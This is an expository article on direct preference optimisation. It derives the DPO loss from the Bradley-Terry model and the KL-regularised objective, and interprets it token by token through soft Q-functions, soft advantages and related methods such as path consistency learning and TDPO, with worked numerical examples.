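# Direct preference optimisation as an estimator of token-level policies, and the assumptions it rests on

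## What are preference optimisation and a token-level policy?

Preference optimisation is a family of methods for training a language model on judgements about which of two responses is better. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), does this with a single loss function and without reinforcement learning. The judgements compare whole responses, but the model writes one token at a time. A token-level policy is the model's rule for choosing the next token, which gives each possible token a probability based on the text so far.

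### How a language model writes

A token is a word or a piece of a word. For example, "learning" can be one token or can split into "learn" and "-ing" (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026, *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*). Meta's Llama 3 has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens. To write a response, a model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, draws one, appends it to the text and repeats the process until it draws a special token that ends the response. The *prefix* $s$ is the prompt together with the response tokens generated so far.

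The probability of a whole response $y$ to a prompt $x$ is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed from the prefix before it:

$$\pi(y\mid x)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}\pi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t}).$$

As a running example, suppose someone asks a model where the printer is, and the model has only three possible answers. Each word is one token, and the end marker can be ignored. The first word is "Upstairs" with probability 0.8 and "Unsure" with probability 0.2. After "Upstairs", the next word is "somewhere" with probability 0.625 and "left" with probability 0.375. Multiplying the token probabilities in each answer gives 0.5 for "Upstairs somewhere", 0.3 for "Upstairs left" and 0.2 for "Unsure".

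### Learning from comparisons

A model trained only to predict internet text is a poor assistant. Developers usually fine-tune it first on example answers and then on comparisons between answers. In an example from Zeng and colleagues, the prompt is a question about how to reply to a professor's email about a late assignment. The preferred response suggests an apology and a new deadline, and the other suggests writing that you were busy and that professors have to deal with it.

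To turn such choices into a training signal, one needs an assumption about how people make them. The usual one is the *Bradley-Terry model*, which also underlies the Elo ratings of chess players. It assumes that each response has a numerical reward $r(x,y)$, and that the chance of preferring one response to another is the logistic function of their difference in reward:

$$P(y_1\succ y_2\mid x)=\sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big),\qquad \sigma(u)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-u}}.$$

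If "Upstairs left" has reward 2 and "Upstairs somewhere" has reward 1, people choose the first about 73% of the time. The formula follows if a person perceives each reward with independent, Gumbel-distributed noise added and picks the response with the larger total. Real judgements can violate it, for instance when the pooled preferences of several people favour A over B, B over C, and C over A.

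Choice probabilities depend only on the differences in reward between answers. Adding 10 to the reward of every answer about the printer leaves these probabilities unchanged, so comparisons cannot determine the overall level of reward for a prompt.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers use the Bradley-Terry model to fit a *reward model*. This is typically a copy of the language model with an extra layer that outputs one number, $r(x,y)$, for a prompt $x$ and a response $y$. Training makes the observed choices as probable as possible by minimising the average of $-\log\sigma(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l))$, where $y_w$ is the response that won the comparison and $y_l$ the one that lost.

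The developers then train the language model to score well on the reward model. Pure maximisation would be a mistake, because the reward model is reliable only for responses like those it was fitted on, and because the language model could collapse onto a handful of high-scoring answers. So they penalise departures from a fixed *reference model* $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, normally the model from which this stage of training starts. The result is the *regularised objective*:

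$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big).$$

The KL divergence is the average of $\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$ over responses generated by $\pi$. It is zero when the two models match and large when $\pi$ often generates responses that the reference model almost never would. $\beta$ is the weight of the penalty, so a small $\beta$ allows large departures. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) attributes this two-step method, fitting a reward and then maximising it with a penalty, to Christiano and colleagues (2017). The second step normally needs a reinforcement learning algorithm such as proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which generates responses from the model during training and adjusts the model according to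 their scores.

### The derivation of DPO

DPO removes the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning. The derivation has four steps.

It starts from the fact that the regularised objective has an exact solution, if $\pi$ may be any distribution over responses at all:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta},\qquad Z(x)=\sum_{y}\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

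The optimal policy $\pi^*$ multiplies each response's reference probability by a factor that grows with its reward, then divides by $Z(x)$ so that the probabilities sum to one. Solving this formula for $r$ and substituting the result into the objective gives $\beta\log Z(x)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$. The first term does not depend on $\pi$. The KL divergence in the second is never negative and is zero only when $\pi=\pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the only distribution that maximises the objective.

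Suppose the three printer answers have rewards of 1 ("Upstairs somewhere"), 2 ("Upstairs left") and 0 ("Unsure"). With $\beta=1$, their probabilities change from 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to about 0.36, 0.59 and 0.05. With $\beta=10$ they hardly change (0.49, 0.33, 0.18), while with $\beta=0.1$ the probability of "Upstairs left" rises above 99.9%.

This solution is no use as it stands, since $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible response. A vocabulary of 128,000 tokens allows more than $10^{102}$ sequences of twenty tokens. But one can take logarithms and turn the formula round, so that it expresses the reward through the optimal policy:

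$$r(x,y)=\beta\big[\log\pi^*(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big]+\beta\log Z(x).$$

For "Upstairs left" at $\beta=1$ the first term is 0.67 and the second is 1.33, which together give back the reward of 2.

The normaliser is still there, but it depends only on the prompt. The Bradley-Terry model uses the difference in reward between two responses to the same prompt, and in that difference $\beta\log Z(x)$ cancels:

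$$r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}.$$

The last step puts a trainable model $\pi_\theta$ in the place of $\pi^*$. This gives every response an *implicit reward*, which I abbreviates:

$$I_\theta(y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}.$$

Training then fits $\pi_\theta$ to the comparisons exactly as one would fit a reward model, with the implicit reward in the place of the reward model's score:

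$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\Big[\log\sigma\big(I_\theta(y_w)-I_\theta(y_l)\big)\Big].$$

Everything in this expression is easy to compute from a fixed set of comparisons. The KL penalty is no longer a separate term; it enters only implicitly, through the reference model (*A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*, 2025).

At the start of training, $\pi_\theta$ equals $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, so both implicit rewards are zero and the predicted chance of each observed choice is one half. Each update then raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the other, most strongly for pairs that the implicit reward ranks in the wrong order. When Rafailov and colleagues removed this weighting, the model could degenerate.

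Rafailov et al. also proved that, under mild assumptions, writing the reward in this form loses no generality. Reward functions that differ only by a term that depends on the prompt alone predict the same choices and have the same optimal policy. Each family of such functions contains one that equals $\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$ for some model $\pi$, and DPO selects that one.

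In their experiments, with models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO did about as well as RLHF. As judge, GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries of Reddit posts to human-written ones about 61% of the time, against 57% for PPO at its best setting. Later results are more mixed. Zeng and colleagues reproduce a comparison on dialogue data in which GPT-4 favoured the PPO model in 42% of cases and the DPO model in 30%, and judged the rest ties.

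### Generation as a decision process

The derivation treats a response as a single choice from a very large set of possible responses. Reinforcement learning offers a finer description, in which a system passes through a series of *states*, takes an *action* in each and collects rewards on the way. *From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) applies this description to language models. The state is the prefix, the action is the next token, and the next state is the prefix with that token appended. The process begins with a prompt and stops at the token that ends the response. Only the draw of the token is random, since appending "left" to "Upstairs" always produces "Upstairs left". When the reward comes from a model that scores finished responses, the reward is zero for every token except the last, for which it is $r(x,y)$.

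A *policy* $\pi(a\mid s)$ gives the probability of each action $a$ in each state $s$, so a language model already is one. The *return* is the sum of the rewards from the present state to the end. (Many applications discount later rewards, but work on language models usually does not.) The other standard quantities are averages of the return, which Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Token-level Direct Preference Optimization*, write out for text generation:

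- The *value* $V_\pi(s)$ is the expected return from prefix $s$ when $\pi$ writes the rest.
- The *Q-function* $Q_\pi(s,a)$ is the expected return when the next token is $a$ and $\pi$ writes the rest after that.
- The *advantage* $A_\pi(s,a)=Q_\pi(s,a)-V_\pi(s)$ is how much better token $a$ is than the policy's average choice at $s$.

Under the reference model in the printer example, the value of the prefix ending in "Upstairs" is $0.625\times1+0.375\times2=1.375$, and the value of the bare prompt is 1.1. Opening with "Upstairs" therefore has an advantage of 0.275. A policy that maximised the ordinary return would always answer "Upstairs left", for a return of 2.

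The regularised objective does not reward such certainty, and it uses "soft" versions of these quantities. They come from soft Q-learning, which *Reinforcement Learning with Deep Energy-Based Policies* (Haarnoja, Tang and colleagues, 2017) developed and tested on simulated swimming and walking robots. Soft Q-learning adds a bonus for entropy, the randomness of the choice of action, so the best policy spreads its probability over all actions according to their Q-values. For language models, the KL penalty replaces this bonus. The change is small because an entropy bonus is equivalent, up to a constant, to a penalty for departing from the uniform distribution.

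The penalty on a whole response is a sum of penalties on its tokens, so one can count it step by step along with the rewards. The *soft value* $V^*(s)$ is the best regularised return obtainable from prefix $s$. The *soft Q-function* is the reward for token $a$ plus the soft value of the prefix it leads to, and the *soft advantage* is the difference between the two:

$$Q^*(s,a)=r(s,a)+V^*(s'),\qquad A^*(s,a)=Q^*(s,a)-V^*(s),$$

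where $s'$ is $s$ with $a$ appended, and $V^*$ is zero once the response has ended. The soft value follows from the Q-values of the possible next tokens:

$$V^*(s)=\beta\log\sum_{a}\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)\,e^{Q^*(s,a)/\beta}.$$

When the only reward comes at the end of the response, applying this formula backwards from the end shows that the soft value of $s$ is $\beta$ times the logarithm of the reference model's average of $e^{r/\beta}$ over all continuations of $s$. At $\beta=1$, the prefix ending in "Upstairs" has a soft value of about 1.50. This is between the reference model's average reward of 1.375, which the soft value approaches as $\beta$ grows, and the best attainable reward of 2, which it approaches as $\beta$ shrinks. The soft value of the prompt alone is $\beta\log Z(x)$ from the derivation of DPO, which is 1.33 here. The soft advantage of opening with "Upstairs" is therefore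 about 0.17.

Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues add $\beta\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)$ to the soft Q-function used here. The soft value is the same under both conventions.

### Whole responses and single tokens

The DPO loss depends on the probabilities of complete responses and contains none of these token-level quantities. Each probability is a product over the response's tokens, so its logarithm is a sum. The loss depends on the totals of two such sums, regardless of how much each token contributes.

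Suppose the data contain a single comparison, in which "Upstairs left" beats "Upstairs somewhere". Both responses open with "Upstairs", so that token's contribution to the loss cancels. A model that opens with "Upstairs" 95% of the time can therefore have the same loss as one that does so 10% of the time. If "Upstairs left" beats "Unsure" instead, the opening token does affect the loss, but a model can lower the loss by making "Upstairs" more likely, making "left" more likely after it, or both.

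Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues describe the difficulty as a mismatch between RLHF, which runs reinforcement learning token by token, and the original derivation of DPO, which treats generation as a bandit problem, with a single choice and an immediate reward. A DPO model has to choose its first token before there is a finished response to compare, using probabilities it learned from finished responses. The four steps of the derivation do not show whether those probabilities are right for choosing the next token, or define what "right" would mean for an incomplete text.

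## How does a loss on whole responses define a policy for each next token?

Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues derived the DPO loss a second time, starting from the token-by-token decision process. This derivation shows that, under the optimal policy, each token's share of the implicit reward is that token's soft advantage.

### The token-level derivation

Write $s_0$ for the prompt, $a_t$ for the token chosen at step $t$, $s_{t+1}$ for the prefix that results, and $s_T$ for the finished response. Suppose a model has reached prefix $s$ and will choose all later tokens as well as possible. Choosing token $a$ then brings a regularised return of $Q^*(s,a)$, minus the penalty on $a$ itself. The best distribution over the next token therefore maximises

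$$\sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\Big[Q^*(s,a)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)}\Big].$$

This is the regularised objective again, with tokens in the place of responses and $Q^*$ in the place of the reward, so it has the same kind of solution:

$$\pi^*(a\mid s)=\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)\,e^{(Q^*(s,a)-V^*(s))/\beta}.$$

The soft value $V^*(s)$ acts as the normaliser that makes the probabilities sum to one. This $\pi^*$ is the *conditionally optimal policy*: the next-token distribution that maximises the regularised objective from prefix $s$, provided that $\pi^*$ also chooses all later tokens. Taking logarithms gives

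$$\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)}=Q^*(s,a)-V^*(s)=A^*(s,a).$$

A trained model's *token log-ratio* is $\beta$ times the log of the ratio of a token's probability under that model to its probability under the reference model. According to the equation, the optimal policy's token log-ratio equals the soft advantage.

The next step brings in the reward. The definition of the soft Q-function, $Q^*(s_t,a_t)=r(s_t,a_t)+V^*(s_{t+1})$, is known as the soft Bellman equation. Reinforcement learning normally uses it to compute $Q^*$ from a known reward. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues turn it round to express the reward of a single token:

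$$r(s_t,a_t)=Q^*(s_t,a_t)-V^*(s_{t+1}).$$

Now add up the rewards over a whole response. The value $V^*(s_{t+1})$ that step $t$ subtracts belongs to the same prefix as the Q-value that step $t+1$ contributes, so one can pair them. The last value, $V^*(s_T)$, is zero because the response has ended. This leaves

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r(s_t,a_t)=Q^*(s_0,a_0)+\sum_{t=1}^{T-1}\big[Q^*(s_t,a_t)-V^*(s_t)\big].$$

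Only the Q-value of the opening token lacks a partner. Adding and subtracting $V^*(s_0)$ supplies one, and each pair is then a soft advantage, which equals a token log-ratio:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r(s_t,a_t)=V^*(s_0)+\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t\mid s_t)}.$$

This sum telescopes, meaning its intermediate terms cancel, so the only soft value left in the total reward of a response is that of the prompt.

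In the Bradley-Terry model, $V^*(s_0)$ cancels between two responses to the same prompt, just as $\beta\log Z(x)$, which is the same quantity, did in the original derivation. Putting a trainable model $\pi_\theta$ in the place of $\pi^*$ gives

$$\mathcal{L}=-\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\Big(\sum_{t=0}^{N-1}\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(a_t^w\mid s_t^w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t^w\mid s_t^w)}-\sum_{t=0}^{M-1}\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(a_t^l\mid s_t^l)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t^l\mid s_t^l)}\Big)\Big],$$

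where the preferred response $w$ has $N$ tokens and the other response $l$ has $M$. Each sum is the implicit reward of a whole response, so this is the DPO loss of 2023 written out token by token. (The formula printed in *From r to Q* has $\pi^*$ where the trainable model belongs. Li, He and colleagues (2024), in *2D-DPO*, who build on it to give separate weights to the sentences of a response, write it with $\pi_\theta$.)

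The soft value at the start of the sum, $V^*(s_0)$, cancels only if the two responses answer the same prompt, and the one at the end, $V^*(s_T)$, is zero only if the response is complete. If people compared unfinished responses by the reward earned so far, the soft values of the two stopping points would remain in the formula, and the DPO loss would no longer correctly model their choices.

These steps don't require the reward to come at the end of the response. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues prove that token log-ratios can represent, up to reward shaping, any token-level reward consistent with a Bradley-Terry model that compares responses by their total reward. Reward shaping redistributes reward between tokens without changing the optimal policy.

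### A shorter route

When the only reward comes at the end, the same policy follows without the Bellman equation. The original derivation gives the optimal distribution over complete responses, and any such distribution determines a probability for each next token. The probability of $a$ after $s$ is the total probability of the responses that begin with $s$ followed by $a$, divided by the total probability of the responses that begin with $s$.

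For the optimal distribution, the responses that begin with $s$ have a total probability of

$$\frac{1}{Z(x)}\sum_{y\ \text{begins with}\ s}\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(s\mid x)\,e^{V^*(s)/\beta}.$$

Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}(s\mid x)$ is the probability that the reference model writes the tokens in $s$. The equality holds because $e^{V^*(s)/\beta}$ is the reference model's average of $e^{r/\beta}$ over continuations of $s$. Dividing the expression for $s'$, which is $s$ with $a$ appended, by the expression for $s$ gives

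$$\pi^*(a\mid s)=\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)\,e^{(V^*(s')-V^*(s))/\beta}.$$

Before the last token there is no immediate reward, so $Q^*(s,a)=V^*(s')$ and this policy is the conditionally optimal policy from the longer derivation. At the last token, the response's reward replaces $V^*(s')$.

*Autoregressive Language Models are Secretly Energy-Based Models* (Blondel, Sander and colleagues, 2025) takes this route in general form. An energy-based model scores each complete sequence and assigns it a probability proportional to the exponential of that score. The optimum of the regularised objective is such a model. An autoregressive model, such as a language model, generates one token at a time. The derivation starts from an energy-based model, sums out the last token, divides to obtain that token's conditional probability, and repeats the process back to the first token. The soft Bellman equation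 follows from the chain rule of probability in this derivation.

Computing token rewards from a next-token model takes a number of operations proportional to the vocabulary size times the length of the response. In the reverse direction, computing the next-token model from token rewards takes a number of operations that grows exponentially with the length, because the computation has to cover every possible continuation. DPO avoids this second computation by training the next-token model directly.

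### An example with two tokens

Suppose a vocabulary has two tokens, a and b, and every response has two tokens. Let $\beta=1$, and let the reference model choose each token with probability 0.5. The exponentials of the rewards are 6 for aa, 2 for ab, and 1 each for ba and bb. The reference model gives every response the same probability, so the optimal probabilities are proportional to these exponentials. They are 0.6 for aa, 0.2 for ab, and 0.1 each for ba and bb.

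The token policy follows directly from the probabilities of whole responses. The first token is $a$ with probability $0.6+0.2=0.8$. After $a$, the second token is $a$ with probability $0.6/0.8=0.75$. After $b$, it is $a$ with probability $0.5$.

The soft values give the same answer. After an opening a, the reference model's average of $e^r$ is $(6+2)/2=4$, so the soft value of that prefix is $\ln 4$. After an opening b it is $\ln 1=0$. The average over all four responses is 2.5, so the soft value of the prompt is $\ln 2.5$. The probability of opening with a is therefore

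$$0.5\times e^{\ln 4-\ln 2.5}=0.5\times\frac{4}{2.5}=0.8.$$

Adding up the token log-ratios recovers the reward of each response, apart from the soft value of the prompt:

| Response | Log-ratio of first token | Log-ratio of second token | Sum | Sum plus ln 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| aa | ln 1.6 | ln 1.5 | ln 2.4 | ln 6 |
| ab | ln 1.6 | ln 0.5 | ln 0.8 | ln 2 |
| ba | ln 0.4 | 0 | ln 0.4 | 0 |
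| bb | ln 0.4 | 0 | ln 0.4 | 0 |

DPO starts from people's choices between responses. Suppose many people compare *aa* with *ba*, and 6 in 7 prefer *aa*, as the Bradley-Terry model predicts for these rewards. To match this, a model must make *aa* six times as probable as *ba*. The optimal policy does this ($0.8\times0.75$ against $0.2\times0.5$). So does a model that opens with *a* half the time, then chooses *a* as the second token 90% of the time after *a* and 15% of the time after *b* ($0.5\times0.9$ against $0.5\times0.15$). Both models have the same loss on this comparison.

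Two more comparisons remove the ambiguity. If 75% of people prefer aa to ab, then aa must be three times as probable as ab. Both start with a, so the probability of a after a must be 0.75. An even split between ba and bb likewise fixes the probability of a after b at 0.5. The comparison of aa with ba then fixes the probability that the first token is a at 0.8.

This works because the numbers of unknowns and constraints match. The token policy has three free probabilities, and the rewards of four responses have three independent differences. The numbers also match for any finite set of possible responses, since a distribution over $n$ responses has $n-1$ free numbers however the responses are divided into tokens. If a DPO model matches the difference in reward for every pair of responses, it must therefore equal the optimal policy at every prefix that the optimal policy can reach. The loss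 defines a token-level policy only through the comparisons taken together, since it contains no token-level target.

### Rewards and Q-functions correspond one to one

Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues support their derivation with the lemma that, in text generation, each token-level reward function has exactly one optimal soft Q-function, and each Q-function is optimal for exactly one reward function.

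Two different reward functions cannot share a Q-function. If they differ somewhere, working backwards from the ends of the responses leads to a prefix and token where they differ but agree on everything that can follow. The soft value of the next prefix is then the same under both, so the Q-values differ. Conversely, any function $Q(s,a)$ is optimal for the reward function $r(s,a)=Q(s,a)-V(s')$, where $V$ is computed from $Q$ with the soft value formula.

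The backward argument needs the prefixes to form a tree. Each new token makes the text longer, so a model can never return to an earlier prefix. Many decision processes have loops, where the argument can fail. Suppose a state has a single action, which gives reward $c$ and leads back to the same state. With one action the soft value equals the Q-value, so the Bellman equation becomes $Q=c+Q$. This has no solution if $c$ is nonzero, and any value of $Q$ solves it if $c$ is zero.

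Reinforcement learning usually avoids the problem by multiplying later rewards by a discount factor $\gamma<1$, which makes the solution $c/(1-\gamma)$. Garg, Chakraborty and colleagues (2021) proved a one-to-one correspondence of this kind in *IQ-Learn* for a fixed policy, with a discount but arbitrary transitions. For language models with a maximum length and no loops, Blondel and colleagues derive an explicit formula for the solution without a discount.

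Transitions are deterministic because the next prefix is always $s$ with $a$ appended, so one can recover the reward from the Q-function alone. If the next state were partly random, the Bellman equation would contain an average over possible next states, and recovering the reward would require their probabilities. The values along an actual response would also no longer cancel in the telescoping sum.

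A language model computes a raw score, or *logit*, for each token and turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating and normalising them. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues include $\beta\log\pi_{\text{ref}}$ in the Q-function. Under this convention, the logits are a soft Q-function when the model samples at temperature $\beta$. The lemma therefore implies that every language model is the optimal soft Q-function of some reward, though this result is weaker than it sounds.

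That includes models with no preference training. A model that reproduces the distribution of internet text is optimal for a reward equal to the log-probability of the text, if an entropy bonus with $\beta=1$ replaces the KL penalty. In the two-token example, a model that opens with b 80% of the time and follows it with another b 75% of the time produces bb with probability 0.6. This model is exactly optimal for a reward that favours bb, even though people in the example like bb no better than ba and much less than aa.

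The fact that a Q-function is optimal for some reward is therefore no evidence that people hold that reward. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues acknowledge that this reward "may not be smooth or well-behaved", and that the training data determine how closely the learned advantages match those of the true reward. The connection to human preferences has to come from fitting the model to the comparisons.

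Different Q-functions can also give the same policy. Adding 5 to every logit at one prefix leaves the probabilities unchanged, but it changes the Q-function and hence the reward that the lemma assigns to that Q-function. A model's behaviour therefore determines its token rewards only up to reward shaping.

### Can next-token prediction look ahead?

A next-token model that has $Q^*$ accounts for future text without searching through continuations, because $Q^*$ includes the soft value of everything that can follow. Blondel and colleagues argue that the optimum of next-token training also accounts for future text, and that failures must come from the difficulty of reaching that optimum. They are responding to researchers who have argued that such training is too short-sighted to produce a model that does this.

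They tested the correspondence on synthetic language models small enough to enumerate all sequences. One network gave each complete sequence a single score, while another predicted the next token from the preceding text. When trained on the same examples, the two networks reached the same minimum loss, and their loss curves were nearly identical throughout training. Applying the formula for $Q^*$ to the whole-sequence network also closely reproduced the next-token network's logits.

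This is good evidence for the mathematics, but the experiment trained these networks on example responses by maximum likelihood and did not involve comparisons or DPO. Blondel and colleagues also point out that the next-token model is harder to learn than a score for complete responses, because it must represent both the immediate reward and a summary of all possible futures using only the text so far. They leave open how much harder. If the model's logits contain errors, its KL divergence from the optimal distribution is at most $2T$ times the largest error, where $T$ is the maximum length, so the guarantee weakens as responses get longer.

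### Comparison with soft Q-learning

DPO learns a soft Q-function, but in a very different way from soft Q-learning. Soft Q-learning takes a state $s$, an action $a$, a reward $r(s,a)$ and the next state $s'$. It computes $V(s')$ from its current Q-values at $s'$, then moves $Q(s,a)$ towards $r(s,a)+V(s')$. Learning one estimate from another is called *bootstrapping*.

In the two-token example, soft Q-learning would first learn from the rewards that the second tokens after a have Q-values of $\ln 6$ and $\ln 2$. These give the prefix a soft value of $\ln 4$, which becomes the target for the opening token. That target is wrong until the later values are right. The process converges to the correct values if each state-action pair has its own table entry. Methods of this type can be unstable and often need extensive tuning when they use neural networks and data from another policy, according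 to *Bridging the Gap Between Value and Policy Based Reinforcement Learning* (Nachum, Norouzi and colleagues, 2017).

DPO adds up the token log-ratios of each of two complete responses and adjusts the difference between the sums to fit the observed choice. It never computes a target from its own estimates of later values, so errors in those estimates cannot spread backwards through the targets. However, each comparison supplies only one constraint on all the tokens of the two responses, whereas soft Q-learning has a separate equation for each token.

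Nachum and colleagues developed a method that lies between these two. They showed that the optimal policy and its soft values satisfy a consistency condition along any sequence of actions, whether or not the policy would be likely to choose them. Without a discount, and with a KL penalty in the place of their entropy bonus, the condition for $d$ tokens is

$$V^*(s_0)-V^*(s_d)=\sum_{t=0}^{d-1}\Big[r(s_t,a_t)-\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t\mid s_t)}\Big].$$

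Their algorithm, path consistency learning, trains a policy and a value estimate to reduce the squared violation of this condition. When $d=1$ and a single network represents both the policy and the value, it becomes a form of soft Q-learning.

DPO corresponds to the other extreme, where $d$ is the length of the whole response. The final value is then zero, and the condition becomes the telescoped sum from the derivation of DPO. Subtracting the conditions for two responses to the same prompt also removes $V^*(s_0)$, so no value has to be estimated. The resulting condition is that the difference in implicit reward between the two responses must equal their difference in reward. Path consistency learning would need to observe those rewards, whereas DPO infers their difference from people's choices.

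Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues describe DPO as an inverse Q-learning algorithm that satisfies the Bellman equation. The equation holds throughout training because it defines the implied reward. In soft Q-learning, the Bellman error measures how much remains to be learned. In DPO this error is always zero, so it cannot be used to tell whether the model has learned the right preferences.

Each DPO update changes the implied reward, and the policy is always optimal for the current one, so DPO does not behave like an algorithm that climbs towards higher reward. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues therefore do not claim that the implied Q-values should rise during training. They consider it largely an open empirical question whether DPO works better than fitting a reward first and then improving a policy against it.

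### Origins of the derivation

Most of these ideas are older than DPO. In 2008 Brian Ziebart and colleagues published a maximum-entropy method for inverse reinforcement learning, the task of inferring a reward from examples of behaviour. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues take the exponential formula for the optimal policy from Ziebart's 2010 thesis. Soft Q-learning (Haarnoja and colleagues) and path consistency learning (Nachum and colleagues) both date from 2017. The survey *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes Trust-PCL, a follow-up to path consistency learning that regularises its objective with relative entropy, also called the KL divergence. This brought the method closer to the penalty now used for language models.

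The idea of solving the Bellman equation for the reward, given the Q-function, comes from Garg and colleagues, who studied how to imitate an expert from demonstrations when the reward is unknown. Earlier methods often trained a reward function and a policy against each other, and this training tended to be unstable. Their method, IQ-Learn, trains only a Q-function, because the policy and the reward can both be computed from it. On Atari games it outperformed earlier imitation methods by a factor of 3 to 7, and the rewards it recovered correlated strongly with the true ones.

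Hejna and Sadigh later applied the inversion to preferences, and Watson and colleagues used the log-ratio as a reward for imitation. According to Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, these related methods still needed a reinforcement learning loop, and the versions by Garg and colleagues and by Hejna and Sadigh also needed a discount factor below one. Language models don't need the discount because text generation never revisits a prefix, and they don't need the loop because the model's own probabilities already give the optimal policy for the reward being fitted.

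## What makes a next-token policy optimal given the text so far?

The conditionally optimal policy $\pi^*(a\mid s)$ is optimal only for a given reward, reference model and $\beta$, and only if $\pi^*$ also chooses every later token. Changing any of these conditions can change which token is best after the same text. If the reference model generates the later tokens instead, a different policy is optimal, which the training methods TDPO and TBPO are designed to learn.

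### Why the later tokens matter

Suppose a prompt asks for a proof and the model has two possible first tokens. Token a starts an attempt at a full proof, which earns a reward of 10 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails. The reference model completes the proof with probability 0.1. Token b starts a partial answer that always earns 2. The reference model chooses a and b equally often, and $\beta=1$.

The soft value after a is $\ln(0.1\,e^{10}+0.9)\approx7.70$, and after b it is 2. The optimal policy therefore opens with a with probability

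$$\frac{e^{7.70}}{e^{7.70}+e^{2}}\approx0.997.$$

This is the right choice for a model that then follows $\pi^*$, which completes the proof more than 99.9% of the time after $a$. Its average reward after $a$ is almost 10, and the penalty for departing from the reference model is about 2.3. The difference is the soft value, 7.70.

A model that copies only the first choice of $\pi^*$ and then continues like the reference model gets an average reward of 1 after a and 2 after b. Since it nearly always opens with a, its overall average is about 1.0, below the 1.5 that the reference model gets by choosing at random. Opening with a is better than opening with b only if the model then completes the proof more than one time in five. A DPO model that estimates $\pi^*$ well at the first token but badly afterwards could fall short of that rate, and so could a good model with a length limit that cuts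 off its proofs.

The choice also depends on $\beta$. At $\beta=10$ the soft value after a is only 1.59, and the probability that $\pi^*$ opens with a is slightly below one half. The two tokens are equally good at a $\beta$ of about 6.6. The choice depends on the reference model too. If that model completed one proof in 10,000 instead of one in ten, then at $\beta=1$ the soft value after a would be 1.16, and $\pi^*$ would open with a only 30% of the time. A completed proof would still earn a reward of 10, but the penalty for raising the probability of such a rare continuation would cancel most of it.

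The policy $\pi^*$ is optimal given the text so far, even if that text is poor. If the prefix already contains a mistake, $\pi^*$ is the best way to continue from there.

### When the reference model writes the rest

Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues define $Q^*$ by the future return when $\pi^*$ chooses the later tokens. *Controlled Decoding from Language Models* (2023) instead defines the value of an unfinished response as its expected reward when the reference model completes it. $Q_{\text{ref}}$, $V_{\text{ref}}$ and $A_{\text{ref}}$ denote the reference model's ordinary Q-function, value and advantage. In the proof example, $Q_{\text{ref}}$ is 1 for a and 2 for b.

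Token-level direct preference optimisation (TDPO), the method of Zeng, Liu and colleagues, starts from these quantities. At each prefix $s$ it seeks the next-token distribution that maximises

$$\sum_a\pi(a\mid s)\,A_{\text{ref}}(s,a)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid s)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid s)\big).$$

The value $V_{\text{ref}}(s)$ inside the advantage is the same for every token, so it does not affect the choice. The solution has the usual exponential form:

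$$\tilde\pi(a\mid s)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)\,e^{Q_{\text{ref}}(s,a)/\beta}}{Z(s)},\qquad Z(s)=\sum_a\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)\,e^{Q_{\text{ref}}(s,a)/\beta}.$$

Call $\tilde\pi$ the *one-step policy*, because it improves one token and leaves the rest to the reference model.

 In the proof example, $\tilde\pi$ opens with a with probability $1/(1+e)\approx0.27$, where $\pi^*$ does so with probability 0.997.

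The two policies are the same at the last token of a response, because nothing follows it. At earlier tokens they differ because the soft value of a prefix exceeds $V_{\text{ref}}$ when the rewards of its continuations vary. When this variation is small, the excess is approximately the variance of the reward divided by $2\beta$. After b, the reward is always 2, so both values are 2.

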